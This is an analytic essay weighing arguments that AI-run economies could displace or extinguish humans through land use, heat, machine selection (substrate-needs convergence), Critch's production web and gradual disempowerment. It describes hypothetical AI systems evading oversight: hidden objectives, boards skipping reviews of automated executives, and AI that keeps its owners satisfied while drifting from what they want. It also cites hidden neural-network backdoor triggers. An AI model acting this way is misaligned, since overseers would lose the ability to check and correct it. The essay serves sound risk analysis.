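Most iron ore is iron that has already combined with oxygen. Smelters strip off the oxygen and release it into the air, either by itself or joined to carbon as carbon dioxide. When the iron rusts again, it only takes back as much oxygen as the smelter released. Machines could still cause a net loss of oxygen from the air by storing what smelting releases or by using less oxidized rock, but both would take much more work.

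Removing the atmosphere's oxygen by rusting iron would also release heat. Rusting gives off about 17 million joules for each kilogram of oxygen it binds, and smelting the iron from ordinary ore takes at least that much energy beforehand. Using up all the oxygen would release 2 × 10²⁵ joules. Over 20 years, that averages 33,000 TW, nearly ten times the heat output that would warm Earth by six degrees. Keeping the warming to one degree would mean spreading the process over more than a thousand years. People would pass out with about half the oxygen gone, so reaching that point would take half as long, but the heat would kill them first.

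Burning fuel wouldn't remove the oxygen either. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the world has 20.8 trillion tonnes of coal, including seams that nobody is likely to mine. Burning all of it would use up about 4% of the oxygen in the air, and the carbon dioxide would wreck the climate long before the coal ran out.

### Land

The chemist Ugo Bardi thinks people and AIs would compete for land. *The Limits to AIs*, a 2026 essay he wrote with the AI model Claude, starts from a 1934 biology experiment. Georgii Gause put two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in one flask with one food supply, and one species died out. Two species can't live on the same scarce resource indefinitely. Bardi expects AIs to run on solar power because sunlight is the most abundant energy on Earth, and people need much of the same sunlit land for farming. "Humans risk being paneled out," he writes. At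 the extreme, he imagines Earth as a shiny sphere plated with silicon, on which nothing biological could survive.

The table shows how much land this would take if solar farms yielded 10 watts per square metre, as they do in sunny places. It also shows how much warming the same power would cause if all of it were new heat, assuming one degree of warming for every 590 TW.

| Steady power | What it corresponds to | Doublings from data centres in 2025 | Solar farms needed | Warming if the heat is new |
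|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.055 TW | Data centres in 2025 | 0 | 5,500 km² | Under 0.0001 °C |
| 20 TW | All human energy use | 8.5 | 2 million km², about the size of Mexico | 0.03 °C |
| 280 TW | Solar farms on all the world's barren land | 12.3 | 28 million km² | 0.5 °C |
| 760 TW | The same, plus all cropland and pasture | 13.7 | 76 million km² | 1.3 °C |
| 3,500 TW | Six degrees of warming | 16 | 350 million km², over twice Earth's dry land | 6 °C |

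If machines covered the deserts with solar panels first, they could use 14 times as much energy as humanity does now without taking any farmland. Packing the panels edge to edge would produce about four times as much energy from the same land, and panels could also float on the sea.

But nothing makes machines fill the deserts first. A hectare of solar farm in a sunny place yields nearly 900,000 kilowatt-hours a year, worth about $26,000 at three cents each, while the wheat from an average hectare sells for well under $1,000. Even after paying for panels, the solar company can usually outbid the farmer for land. Panels haven't replaced wheat because people want only so much electricity, and a growing machine economy would remove that limit.

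Bardi doesn't expect the extreme case. He compares the boundary between people and AIs to a treeline, the height on a mountain above which trees give way to grass. Solar panels work poorly in cloudy forests, monsoon valleys and the far north, but people can live there reasonably well. He estimates, without giving a source, that these places make up 30 to 40% of ice-free land. He thinks AIs would mostly leave them alone, mainly because space offers so much more energy.

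Without that last step, the treeline comparison is not very reassuring. Trees can't live above a certain height, but a solar panel under cloud still works, perhaps half as well as one in a desert. If demand kept doubling, owners would start building on cloudy land soon after the sunny land ran out. A line between sunny and cloudy land also wouldn't protect people in Egypt, Pakistan and much of northern India, which are sunny, flat and densely populated.

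Which limit comes first depends on how the machines get their energy. If they burn fossil fuels, the first limit would be greenhouse warming, by a wide margin. Burning ten times as much as today would warm Earth by about a degree every six years, and there is enough coal to keep that up for decades. If they use solar power, the first limit would be farmland. Serious pressure on it could begin before 280 terawatts and would be hard to avoid beyond that. Fission or fusion would spare most of the land, so the first limit would be waste heat, at a few thousand terawatts. In every case, oxygen loss would be the last limit reached.

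### How fast could machines get there?

Energy use has grown by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution. At that rate, it would take about 130 years to rise from today's 20 TW to 280 TW. The case for much faster growth depends on machines doing all the work of building more machines, so that the supply of workers no longer limits the economy.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast a machine economy could grow, using United States government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumes AI that can do any human cognitive work, including operating robots, and adds robots and chips to the goods the economy has to make. He then uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could copy itself. With American production methods from 2017, it would double about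 once a year. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. Giving up fossil fuels brings it closer to two years, and reinvesting only half of the output gives a doubling time of 20 months.

Growth would be slower at first because hardly any of the robots or automated factories exist yet. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and two more to double again. World electricity output now averages about 3.5 TW. If it followed his schedule and then kept doubling every two years, it would reach 280 TW about 15 years after AI became able to do all this work. Binder says current systems are not close to that.

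Other estimates are faster still. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect growth to speed up, with the number of robots doubling one to five times before the growth rate doubles. If the first doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the 16 doublings in the last row of the table would take less than six years. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for economies that double every week, in a final phase when machines can assemble products atom by atom.

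A reader commenting on Davidson and Hadshar's article objects that solar-powered factories can't copy themselves that quickly because of the energy needed to build them. The objection holds against weekly doubling, at least with present technology. A solar panel takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it. An economy that used all its electricity to make new panels would therefore take about eight months to double, and a real one would take longer because it would also have to build everything else. Atom-by-atom manufacturing might need much less energy, but nobody has developed it.

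Binder's figure has a different weakness. His method assumes that an economy a thousand times larger would buy its inputs in the same proportions as today's. He points out that mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would do little harm, but he doesn't consider land. His estimate may be good for the first few doublings, but it doesn't show whether growth would slow down as solar panels spread onto farmland, which is the question that matters most for people's food supply.

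He also answers the objection that some jobs will be hard to automate. If people still had to do one task in 20, he says, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. That limit is higher than the 14-fold increase in energy use that would cover the barren land with panels.

Much of this growth could be for people. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If energy use rose in proportion, it would exceed 200 TW, not counting any energy AI systems used for their own purposes.

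## Could selection among machines push Earth outside the human range without any AI intending it?

Those growth estimates assume that somebody wants the growth, either people seeking wealth or AI systems whose goals require more hardware. According to the substrate-needs convergence argument, selection among machines would reshape Earth even if nobody wanted it to. The argument comes from Forrest Landry, the philosopher whose views on silicon chemistry came up earlier. Remmelt Ellen, a co-organizer of the research programme AI Safety Camp, has written several explanations of it. Will Petillo (2024) sums up its conclusion in *Substrate Needs Convergence*: nobody can build a self-sufficient machine ecosystem that is compatible with biological life, even in principle, so the only way to be safe from one is not to build it.

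"Self-sufficient" means that the machines make, power and repair all their own parts without human labour. No AI system is close to that today, so the argument is about a possible future.

### How it would happen

Machines wear out, so a self-sufficient population of them would have to keep replacing its parts by running mines, chemical plants, chip factories and assembly lines. The replacements wouldn't always match the originals. AI systems would learn new code, revise their hardware and connect old parts in new ways. Some of these changes would have side effects that happened to help the changes spread, and those variants would become more common.

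Suppose automated factories build more automated factories, and each new one copies its control software from the factory that built it. One factory's software, while learning to save power, switches off the scrubbers that clean fluorine compounds out of the exhaust. The factory uses the saved power for construction and builds 5% more factories than the others. Those factories inherit the software, so their scrubbers are off too. If the change starts in one factory in a million and each generation takes a year, half of all factories will have it after about 280 years. The 5% is invented, but even a change with a small advantage can become common if nothing opposes it.

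Landry and Ellen argue that selection would act throughout the machine economy, at every scale from code to power stations, and gradually move Earth towards the conditions machines need. They argue that no built-in correction could catch all of its effects, and that people would die out because the conditions they need barely overlap with those machines need.

Petillo's *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* sets out this argument as eight premises and a conclusion, without endorsing it. He gives reasons to think that an AI can't foresee all its own effects, because sensors are noisy and any model of the world leaves things out. He also gives reasons to think that some of its parts would come to favour growth. But he spends only a few lines on the claim that machines and living things have incompatible needs, which he calls "non-controversial". The most important premise is that keeping an AI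 to its original goals would take more control than any system could have. Petillo says that proving this premise is "beyond the scope of this post" and accepts that the conclusion fails without it.

### No plan required

In instrumental convergence, an AI seeks resources because it reasons that they would help it achieve its goal. The factory software in the example doesn't reason this way. It saves power, as it should, and has no representation of the air outside or of how many copies of itself exist.

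Ellen objects when critics talk about machines having a motive to despoil Earth. He compares selection among machines to the evolution of feathers. Small dinosaurs had hair-like growths on their front legs that later became useful for gliding and then for flying, but no dinosaur grew them in order to fly.

If he is right, giving AI systems good goals won't be enough, because selection could change or bypass those goals. The systems also wouldn't need to be allies, since competing factories could still all end up with their scrubbers off. Substrate-needs convergence would therefore make Earth unlivable without giving AIs any individual or shared interest in that outcome.

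### Would machines evolve?

Natural selection doesn't require cells or DNA. In *The Selfish Machine*, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich list the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for it: individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and those traits affect how well they survive and reproduce.

Machines vary, but much of their variation isn't inherited. When a bearing cracks, its replacement is made from the blueprint and has no crack. Wear and tear therefore contributes very little to selection. But changes to designs and software can pass to every later copy. Ellen adds that an AI might try out hardware in the real world and keep whatever worked. Its designs could then pick up properties that nobody had measured.

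The third condition is harder to meet. The factory software affects how many copies of itself exist, but most machine parts have no such influence. A bearing doesn't make bearings, and a very durable one might lead to fewer orders. If a central design office chooses the parts for every factory, a part spreads because the office picks it. That is still selection, but the office can make clean air one of its criteria.

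A commenter on Ellen's *Deconfusing AI and evolution* asks how a single AI could evolve without competitors. Ellen replies that a single AI would be a changing population of parts, and that some pieces of code inside it could spread at the expense of others. Linda Linsefors, in *Projects I would like to see possibly at AI Safety Camp*, compares this to cancer. She thinks a lone AI would need perfect defences against it, while several AIs would still face selection because they would compete with each other. A species survives cancer partly because a tumour usually dies with its host instead of spreading to other members, but a single AI that ran the whole planet would have no other members to survive it.

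Inspectors can keep the problem small without catching every altered factory, as long as they remove the fault faster than it spreads. Suppose they find 6% of the altered factories in each generation and restore their software. The altered factories still build 5% more, but 1.05 × 0.94 is about 0.987, so their share shrinks by a little over 1% each generation. If the same fault keeps arising in one new factory in a million, the altered share settles at about one in 13,000.

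Ellen has a good reply to this. Inspections also select, because they remove the variants that inspectors can recognize and leave the others. A variant that nobody can recognize is never removed, so it spreads as before. But a change has to be large before it kills everyone, so inspectors might notice fluorine compounds building up in the air even if they never find the fault in the software.

People have damaged their own habitat without intending to. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer, which surprised nearly everyone, and within two years governments had agreed to cut the chemicals responsible. But people needed the ozone layer, and Petillo points out that our dependence on the living world gives us a reason to correct our mistakes. Machines wouldn't share this dependence, so they would have to value human life for some other reason, and keep valuing it.

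### Copying without errors

Several commenters on these essays object that computers already copy software almost perfectly. One method checks copies with a hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. A 256-bit hash has 2²⁵⁶ possible fingerprints, or about 10⁷⁷, so the chance that an accidentally damaged file keeps the same fingerprint is about one in 10⁷⁷.

If machines checked a trillion trillion damaged files every second for ten billion years, they would make about 3 × 10⁴¹ checks, and the expected number of damaged files that passed would be about 3 × 10⁻³⁶. A human baby, by comparison, has several dozen new mutations. The computers running the checks could break down, but many copies of the AI could check one another and shut down any that had gone wrong.

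Ellen accepts that this works for single bits. In the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, he also grants that backups work well in aircraft, where the code isn't constantly changing. But he objects that a hash shows only that a file hasn't changed, not that it was safe to begin with, and that a learning system changes its own files by design. The factory software in the example learned to switch off the scrubbers during normal operation. Every later copy would pass the hash check, so the check would preserve the fault.

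Faults of that kind require someone to judge what the software does. Ellen cites a result from cryptography showing that a person who trains a neural network can hide a trigger in it that no practical test will find, even with full access to the network. This is good evidence that inspecting software isn't always enough. But skilled people have to construct the trigger, and selection has no designer.

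A commenter on *Deconfusing AI and evolution* suggests keeping the most capable part of the AI fixed. A controller with unchanging goals could direct simpler machines that learned and adapted. Ellen thinks fixed constraints would limit how well the AI could adapt to a complicated world, perhaps so much that it would never become self-sufficient. The commenter reasonably asks where that limit lies, since a trade-off can exist without mattering in practice. The answer would have to come from engineering.

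In the *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* thread, a forum user called Dakara proposes 100 layers of defence, or 10,000 if necessary. If each of 100 layers had a 1% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the rest, the chance of all 100 failing in the same year would be 10⁻²⁰⁰. But if there were also a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a flaw that defeats every layer, because they all run on the same kind of chip, the chance of that flaw appearing within 500 years would be about 39%, however many layers were added. Dakara suggests making the defences different from one another. This would help if they also differed in their hardware and in the methods used to design it.

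Landry gives the example of the door panel that came off a Boeing 737 Max in flight in 2024, a flaw that got past every layer. Boeing and its regulator both had procedures that should have prevented it. He argues that control fails wherever nobody thought to look, and that there will always be such places. But the accident didn't set off a series of worse ones. Regulators grounded similar aircraft, mechanics checked the bolts, and flying remained very safe. Landry answers that one mistake by a powerful enough AI could kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it. That may be true of a sudden catastrophe, but substrate-needs convergence is supposed to be gradual, which leaves more time to notice it.

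### The impossibility claim

Ellen's argument that control must fail starts from the premise that an AI can control only a small fraction of its effects on the world, while selection can act on any of them. To control an effect, the AI has to sense it, model it, predict what will happen, compare the prediction with its goals and then act.

This is true, but a controller doesn't need to track everything. A thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking individual air molecules. Petillo anticipates this point and says that the random motions of gas molecules average out, whereas in other systems, tiny errors grow until prediction fails. An example is the three-body problem, the motion of three objects that attract one another by gravity. He asks which kind of system the world is more like.

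The answer probably depends on what we want to control. Nobody can forecast London's weather for a particular day six months ahead, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Much of what people need to survive, such as a suitable average temperature and enough oxygen, is more like the seasonal difference than the daily weather. Systems in which errors grow can also be controllable. The gravity of the sun and Earth makes the James Webb Space Telescope's orbit unstable, so its operators measure its position and correct it with a small engine burn every few weeks. They can do this without being able to predict its path years ahead.

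In the comments, Petillo offers a formula for the dispute:

y = xᵃ − xᵇ

where y is the AI's effect on the world (positive is good), x is its capability, a is how fast its power to control itself grows with capability, and b is how fast the amount it has to control grows. With a = 2 and b = 3, an AI with a capability of 10 has an effect of 100 − 1,000 = −900. With those two values swapped, the effect is +900. If b is larger, the AI does good only while its capability is below 1, and Petillo suspects that such a weak AI couldn't prevent disasters, including the building of other AIs.

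Nobody has measured a or b. Petillo says he isn't sure what a proof that b is larger would look like, and that he found the writing he has seen on the mathematics too complex to follow. In at least one biological case, defences have kept up with size. Elephants have about 100 times as many cells as people, and each cell could in principle turn cancerous, but elephants don't get more cancer than we do. One likely reason is that they have about 20 copies of a gene that stops damaged cells from dividing, while we have one.

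Landry also appeals to a mathematical result that he says shows no program can determine, even approximately, whether an arbitrary program has some abstract property, such as being safe. This goes further than Rice's theorem, the established result that Ellen's circle cites. Under that theorem, no program can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or all lack it. The theorem doesn't rule out approximate answers, and a safety checker doesn't need to judge every possible program, because it can reject any program it can't prove safe. It would also reject many harmless programs, so the AI would adapt more slowly.

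Landry replies that a learning AI amounts to the general case, since nobody can predict what it will learn. The checker could still refuse to install anything the AI had learned until there was a proof. The bigger obstacle is that nobody knows how to write "leaves Earth livable for people" as a property that a checker could test. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a guarantee of safety, but it doesn't prove that safety is impossible.

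When a commenter asked for a link to the proof, Ellen didn't give one. He asked whether readers would recognize a proof in an unfamiliar notation, and said they would first have to spend time understanding the overall shape of the argument. Some important proofs have been very hard to read, so this doesn't show that Landry is wrong. But people who haven't seen a proof have no reason to be certain of its conclusion.

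### The 500-year estimate

Landry estimates that selection among self-sufficient machines would take less than 500 years to cause extinction across the whole ecosystem. Life on Earth took about 3.7 billion years to produce a species capable of starting a mass extinction. Ellen gives four reasons for the difference:

- Machines would start with working software and factories made by people, while life started from nothing.
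- Hardware is standardized, so a useful piece of code can spread quickly without anyone moving much matter.
- Machines can produce new hardware in days to months, while people take decades to grow up.
- Earth is a long way from the conditions machines need, so they would change it more than living things do.

The first three are good reasons to expect machines to evolve faster than animals. The fourth doesn't fit today's machines, which run well on Earth as it is. Even if it were true, having more to change could just as easily make the process take longer.

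None of the four implies a particular number of years. In the comments on *Deconfusing AI and evolution*, Ellen says that calculating the rate is "above my paygrade". The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the altered factories had a 1% advantage instead of 5%, they would need nearly 1,400 years to make up half the total. If each generation also took a month instead of a year, they would need about 116 years. With good enough inspections, they would never reach half. One commenter expects a superintelligent AI to correct its errors so well that the effect might not be measurable before the sun dies.

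### Engineering against evolution

An AI that noticed the scrubber problem could fix every factory with one software update, which might take a day. Selection would have taken centuries to spread the fault. This difference in speed is the usual reason for thinking that deliberate design would beat evolution.

In *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?*, Ellen argues that evolution is a physical process that also happens outside computers and can act on effects no designer has thought about. He grants that it is a poor algorithm to run on a computer. He says elsewhere that people designed the camera far faster than evolution produced the eye, but that a camera can't heal or clean itself.

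That shows how thorough evolution can be when it has plenty of time. But to keep people alive, engineers would only have to keep a limited number of conditions within range and update the machines whenever a condition began to drift. They wouldn't have to match everything evolution does.

Dakara gives human birth rates as an example of intelligence resisting selection. Evolution favours having more surviving children, yet people in much of the world are having fewer, and the global population may soon start to shrink. But reliable contraception has been common for only two or three generations. The commenter who expects AI to correct its errors so well is much less hopeful about people, and thinks that without more advanced technology, cultures devoted to having as many children as possible would dominate within a few thousand generations. Ellen agrees. A few thousand human generations is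 at least 50,000 years, so they could both be right about the long run while Dakara is right about the next few centuries.

### How different do the needs have to be?

Petillo supports the claim of incompatible needs by citing the heat and chemicals used to make silicon wafers, but chipmakers keep these inside sealed equipment. Ellen says it's misleading to focus on temperature and pressure, because machines would also need countless subtler conditions. Elsewhere he lists low oxygen, little water and toxic chemicals among machines' needs. But today's computers run well in ordinary air, and making their chips takes a lot of water.

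The argument would be stronger if it assumed only that machines tolerate conditions that harm people. The factories in the example don't need fluorine compounds in the air, but they tolerate them, and scrubbers use power. Selection could therefore remove protections that only people need, even if machines would run equally well with them. The danger would then depend on how much power and other resources machines must use to keep Earth livable. If a protection uses almost none, variants without it gain almost no advantage, and occasional inspections would be enough to preserve it.

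### Leaving Earth, living together or shutting down

Even if machines did most of their growing on other planets, those that stayed on Earth would have its resources to themselves and would multiply. Ellen compares expecting machines to grow elsewhere to expecting an invasive species in Australia to move to another island. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* says that any barrier between the machines and the living world would have to be perfect forever, because a single gap would let in machines that then consumed everything.

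One gap is fatal only if nobody responds to it. People have removed rats from whole islands long after the rats took over. If a single factory got through and the number of factories doubled every year, there would be about a thousand after ten years. That is plenty of time to find and destroy them, provided someone on Earth is able and willing to do it.

Some species survive by being useful to each other, and a commenter named Mitchell suggests that machines and living things might do the same. Ellen doubts that people would have anything to offer. Self-sufficient machines would do every job better, so he thinks selection would favour those that didn't spend resources on us. Mitchell then asks why there are still cows in India, where most Hindus have long avoided beef even though they could eat it. Ellen answers that cows provide milk and need nearly the same surroundings as people, that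 a few thousand years is short in evolutionary terms, and that nearly every machine would have to show the same restraint. But a few thousand years is much longer than the 500 in Landry's estimate. And India doesn't rely on every individual showing restraint, since many states have laws against slaughtering cows.

If people can work out that an AI won't stay safe, a well-meaning AI could work it out too. One commenter compares such an AI to a villager who learns that he will turn into a werewolf and kills himself to protect his neighbours. Landry thinks the AI might give up on protecting people and pursue something else. Petillo says its options would depend on when it found out. An AI still in the laboratory could tell its makers not to build any more like it. Once it was running the world's factories, trying to shut down could make matters worse, because the parts that were hardest to switch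 off would survive.

### When people do the selecting

A better-known version of the evolutionary argument doesn't depend on self-sufficient machines. In *Introduction to ML Safety*, a set of lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) argues that natural selection is highly likely to act on AI systems and may come to dominate their development. He counts an AI system as fitter when people turn it on or when it gains more users. In a 2023 paper, he argues that AI development in a competitive economy will meet all three of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.

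Boudry and Friederich reply to that paper in *Philosophical Studies*. They agree that AI systems may meet the conditions, but they think the process would be closer to domestication than to evolution in the wild. Farmers and dog breeders choose which animals reproduce, and they often choose docile ones. AI developers and their customers could likewise choose obedient, harmless systems. But Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems could be very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

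Landry's argument begins with machines that have already done so. The comparison with domestication therefore doesn't refute it, but it does suggest that people would have a long time beforehand to choose what kinds of machines exist. They might choose badly, as dog breeders did when they produced bulldogs that struggle to breathe because buyers liked flat faces.

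## Could competition among automated firms use up what only people need?

Dog breeders can stop breeding for flat faces because their dogs still depend on people for food. Companies also depend on people, as workers, customers and shareholders, but *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes how that dependence might end. A multipolar world has several AI-equipped powers, none of which controls the rest.

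### From management software to lost farmland

The story starts when tech companies release "management assistants", software that reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work, including settling quarrels between colleagues. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through almost every industry.

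The most automated firms make deals fastest and start trading mainly with one another. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities link up with factories whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can keep going without buying anything from outside their network, which Critch calls the production web. One member then automates software engineering, including improvements to the management software. Within a few years, machines have replaced nearly all the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

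At this stage people are doing well, because the web sells them many goods at very low prices. But the firms find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Each firm seems to aim for maximum production, though its real objectives are hidden in a huge network of numbers that developers once tuned for good business results. Even board members can't tell whether their firms are serving people or just keeping them happy. Lawyers can't prove harm either, since cases under competition law mostly depend on whether consumers are getting a good deal.

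By the time everyone agrees that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are too widespread, well defended and essential to daily life for anyone to stop them. The firms no longer need people's goodwill, so they do less and less for people. Machines can do without farmland, drinking water and oxygen, so these gradually run down until people can no longer survive.

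Oxygen is the weakest of these examples, since heat or lost farmland would kill people long before oxygen ran short. Water could run short much sooner. If machines used the 280 terawatts that solar farms on barren land could supply, and shed all the heat by evaporation, they would need about 3,700 cubic kilometres of water a year, nearly as much fresh water as the world withdraws today. But desalinating a cubic metre of seawater takes about 3 kilowatt-hours, and evaporating it removes about 670 kilowatt-hours of heat. The firms could therefore use seawater instead of river water by spending roughly half a percent of their power on desalination. Critch and his critics disagree about whether firms would accept losses like that.

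### Many routes to the same ending

Critch tells the story several ways. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and keep up with the firms, and regulators demand regular reports on how the firms' spending benefits society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the firms, and those countries' economies boom. Stricter countries have to relax their rules too or lose importance.

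Every version ends in human extinction. Critch calls this kind of process "robust" and "agent-agnostic", meaning it reaches the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the others carry on and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. Fixing a single AI system or firm might therefore achieve very little, because another would take over its part. Critch wants people to reduce the competitive pressure as well as build AI systems that strongly prefer not to harm humanity.

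Competition could also work much faster than the centuries of unplanned selection that Landry describes, because managers copy successful rivals on purpose. Critch's quickest version takes around two years. In it, each factory takes six hours to assemble and starts five more a day. If none shut down, one factory would become more than 300 million in 11 days, or about two for every square kilometre of land. No known technology can build factories nearly that fast, but the slower versions don't depend on this speed.

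### What automated firms could agree on

In the comments under his post, Critch explained why he thinks the firms would fail to agree on keeping their owners alive, even though they trade smoothly with one another. Bargaining is easier when the aim is simple. Two firms can agree to exchange more steel, for example, because both can count it. Human well-being is hard to define and measure, and protecting it may reduce output. The firms therefore make deals about production but not about people, and the economy gradually drifts towards production.

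Critch imagines a board that regularly reviews the decisions of its automated chief executive. The reviews slow the firm down, so the board decides to skip them. The chief executive warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop skipping reviews, but they never reach an agreement. Critch mentions antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors, as one obstacle.

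Critch treats alignment (how far a system does what people want) as a matter of degree, and he worries that small shortfalls multiply. His example is 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times, which is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. This would be a good model if every decision lost a little of what people wanted and nobody ever restored it. Boards that corrected their firms from time to time would prevent most of the loss, so the argument depends on whether competition really does stop them from checking.

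### Would the firms feed their owners?

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, replied that the story only works if the AI systems are misaligned. The machines in it still get electricity and new factories, so he asked why systems that served their owners wouldn't put the same effort into securing food and oxygen if those were desperately short. A chief executive that saw disaster coming would also have every reason to explain it to the board. Christiano considers it a central example of misalignment when a system keeps its owners satisfied from day to day while drifting ever further from what they want.

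Critch was willing to call such firms misaligned. But he thought each one could serve its owners well enough for them to leave it running, while the network of firms as a whole destroyed those owners.

Critch and Christiano also disagreed about where the firms' cooperation would come from. Critch described two cultures that both want to preserve human values. Inside one of them, a faction begins to put efficiency first, too gradually for any leader to object. Its firms pull ahead, and the other culture copies them to keep up. Christiano asked why the faction would pull ahead, since people who care about human flourishing can invest for the future too. He argued that an American widget maker that freely gave its methods to Chinese rivals would lose money, so competition would eliminate the cooperation that Critch's story needs.

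Critch answered that two monopolies might still charge each other less if both benefited. That is true, but their owners would benefit too. Critch didn't supply the concrete case Christiano had asked for, in which firms cooperate their way to overpowering the people they work for. He said he would try to sort out the confusions in a later post. His story is more plausible when firms don't cooperate and each avoids a cost that its rivals also avoid.

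### The price of keeping people alive

The damage this does depends on the size of the cost. Christiano thinks it is so small that firms neglecting people would gain on the others "very, very slowly". Suppose the average owner reinvests 99% of their income, while you reinvest 95% and live on the rest. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he says, your share of it will have fallen by about half.

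The exact figure depends on how saving leads to growth. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction saved, your growth rate is 95/99 of the average, and the part of your share that you keep is

10,000^(95/99) ÷ 10,000 ≈ 0.69

So your share falls to about 69% of what it was, a smaller loss than Christiano estimates. You are also nearly 6,900 times richer than when you started.

Even this exaggerates the cost of staying alive, because you would be spending 5% of an income that keeps rising. Feeding the same number of people doesn't get more expensive just because the economy has grown. If you spent a fixed amount, equal to 5% of your starting income, and reinvested everything else, you would end up with about 95% of the wealth of someone who spent nothing.

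Both calculations leave out land. If energy use rose 10,000-fold along with the economy, it would exceed all the sunlight that Earth absorbs, and growing food would become expensive long before that. If two rival economies both covered their barren land with solar panels, but only one also covered all its cropland and pasture, that one would have about 2.7 times as much power as the other, assuming both have the world's average mix of land. This advantage is far bigger than the one in Christiano's example.

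If both economies spare their farmland, however, neither gives up much growth. An economy that doubles every year grows 2.7-fold in less than a year and a half, and after that it has to find energy elsewhere anyway. A ban on covering farmland would therefore have little effect on growth if everyone obeyed it, but would put an economy that obeyed it alone at a large disadvantage. That disadvantage would be smaller if people lived on crops from a smaller area, or if machines had power sources that needed less land.

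### Would governments step in?

Carl Shulman, who also writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued in the same thread that the world's main powers could enforce agreements of this kind. By his 2021 figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion of the world's $130 trillion in output, and China more than $14 trillion. These governments regulate companies and invade small countries for much less serious reasons than preventing human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, they would warn leaders in advance that everyone, including the leaders themselves, was going to die.

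Shulman thinks the main powers are few enough to reach a deal and rich enough to give up a lot and still stay ahead of everyone smaller. He compares their position to avoiding nuclear war, where leaders would be saving their own lives, rather than to climate policy, where they would be making sacrifices mostly for other people. He accepts that his argument would be weaker if AI let small countries or firms match the main powers.

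Critch responded in 2021 that he saw at least a 10% chance of a race to the bottom this century, in which two or more cultures gradually give up control of their technology until humanity goes extinct against its will. He put the chance of a single power taking over the world at about 3% at most. Both estimates had fallen over the previous three years, partly because AI researchers had become more willing to discuss the dangers. Shulman replied that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with well-aligned advisers, but probably wouldn't.

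His argument is persuasive for a sudden, obvious threat to everyone. Losing farmland would be slower and more uneven. Leaders of a rich country could go on eating for years while food became unaffordable elsewhere, so honest advisers might have no reason to warn them that they would soon die.

### Gradual disempowerment

The governments Shulman relies on could stop serving people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the production web argument from companies to states and culture. They argue that all three have served people fairly well because they could not function without them. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. States likewise need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems took over these roles, much of the pressure to look after people would disappear.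 Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens.

They describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In the milder one, people stay comfortable but control an ever smaller part of the economy. In the extreme one, people struggle to meet basic needs in a world that looks rich, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because suppliers abandon the goods people need when serving machines pays better. Entertainment might still be nearly free, since it would depend mostly on cheap machine thinking rather than on expensive land.

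If wages disappeared, a government could protect people by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. But citizens would then rely on the government for money, and it would no longer need their taxes. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. A ban on covering farmland would have to survive this lobbying for as long as the land was worth taking.

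Kulveit and colleagues quote a much gloomier estimate that Critch published in 2024. He gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of Earth to AI in a way that led to extinction, through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all of them. In most of those cases, he expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. His 2021 figure was a minimum and covered a slightly different event, so we can't tell from the two estimates exactly how far he changed his mind.

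In a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors argues that people could fail to solve collective problems even if each of them had a fully loyal AI representative. The co-author imagines neighbouring states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomats. The diplomats might end the race, or they might compete to be the first to make a threat that can't be withdrawn. The co-author isn't sure which would happen, and says it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together. Nobody has tested this with AI systems nearly that capable.

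### Who would own the machines?

Tom Davidson, whose estimates of rapid industrial growth came up earlier, finds the economic part of the argument unconvincing. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that people would lose their wages but argues that the income would go to the AI companies' owners. The owners could compete without supervising their AI systems by letting the systems invest for them. If AI systems earned wages, cheap copying might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left.

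Davidson expects wealth to end up in very few hands, but he doesn't expect everyone to lose power. He thinks the few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies could coordinate easily if truthful AI warned them of disaster. He guesses that total human disempowerment with well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also asks for concrete examples of strong incentives to harm people, such as an incentive to stop producing food. The farmland comparison is one example, but the incentive is strong only for an economy that expects others to break the rules.

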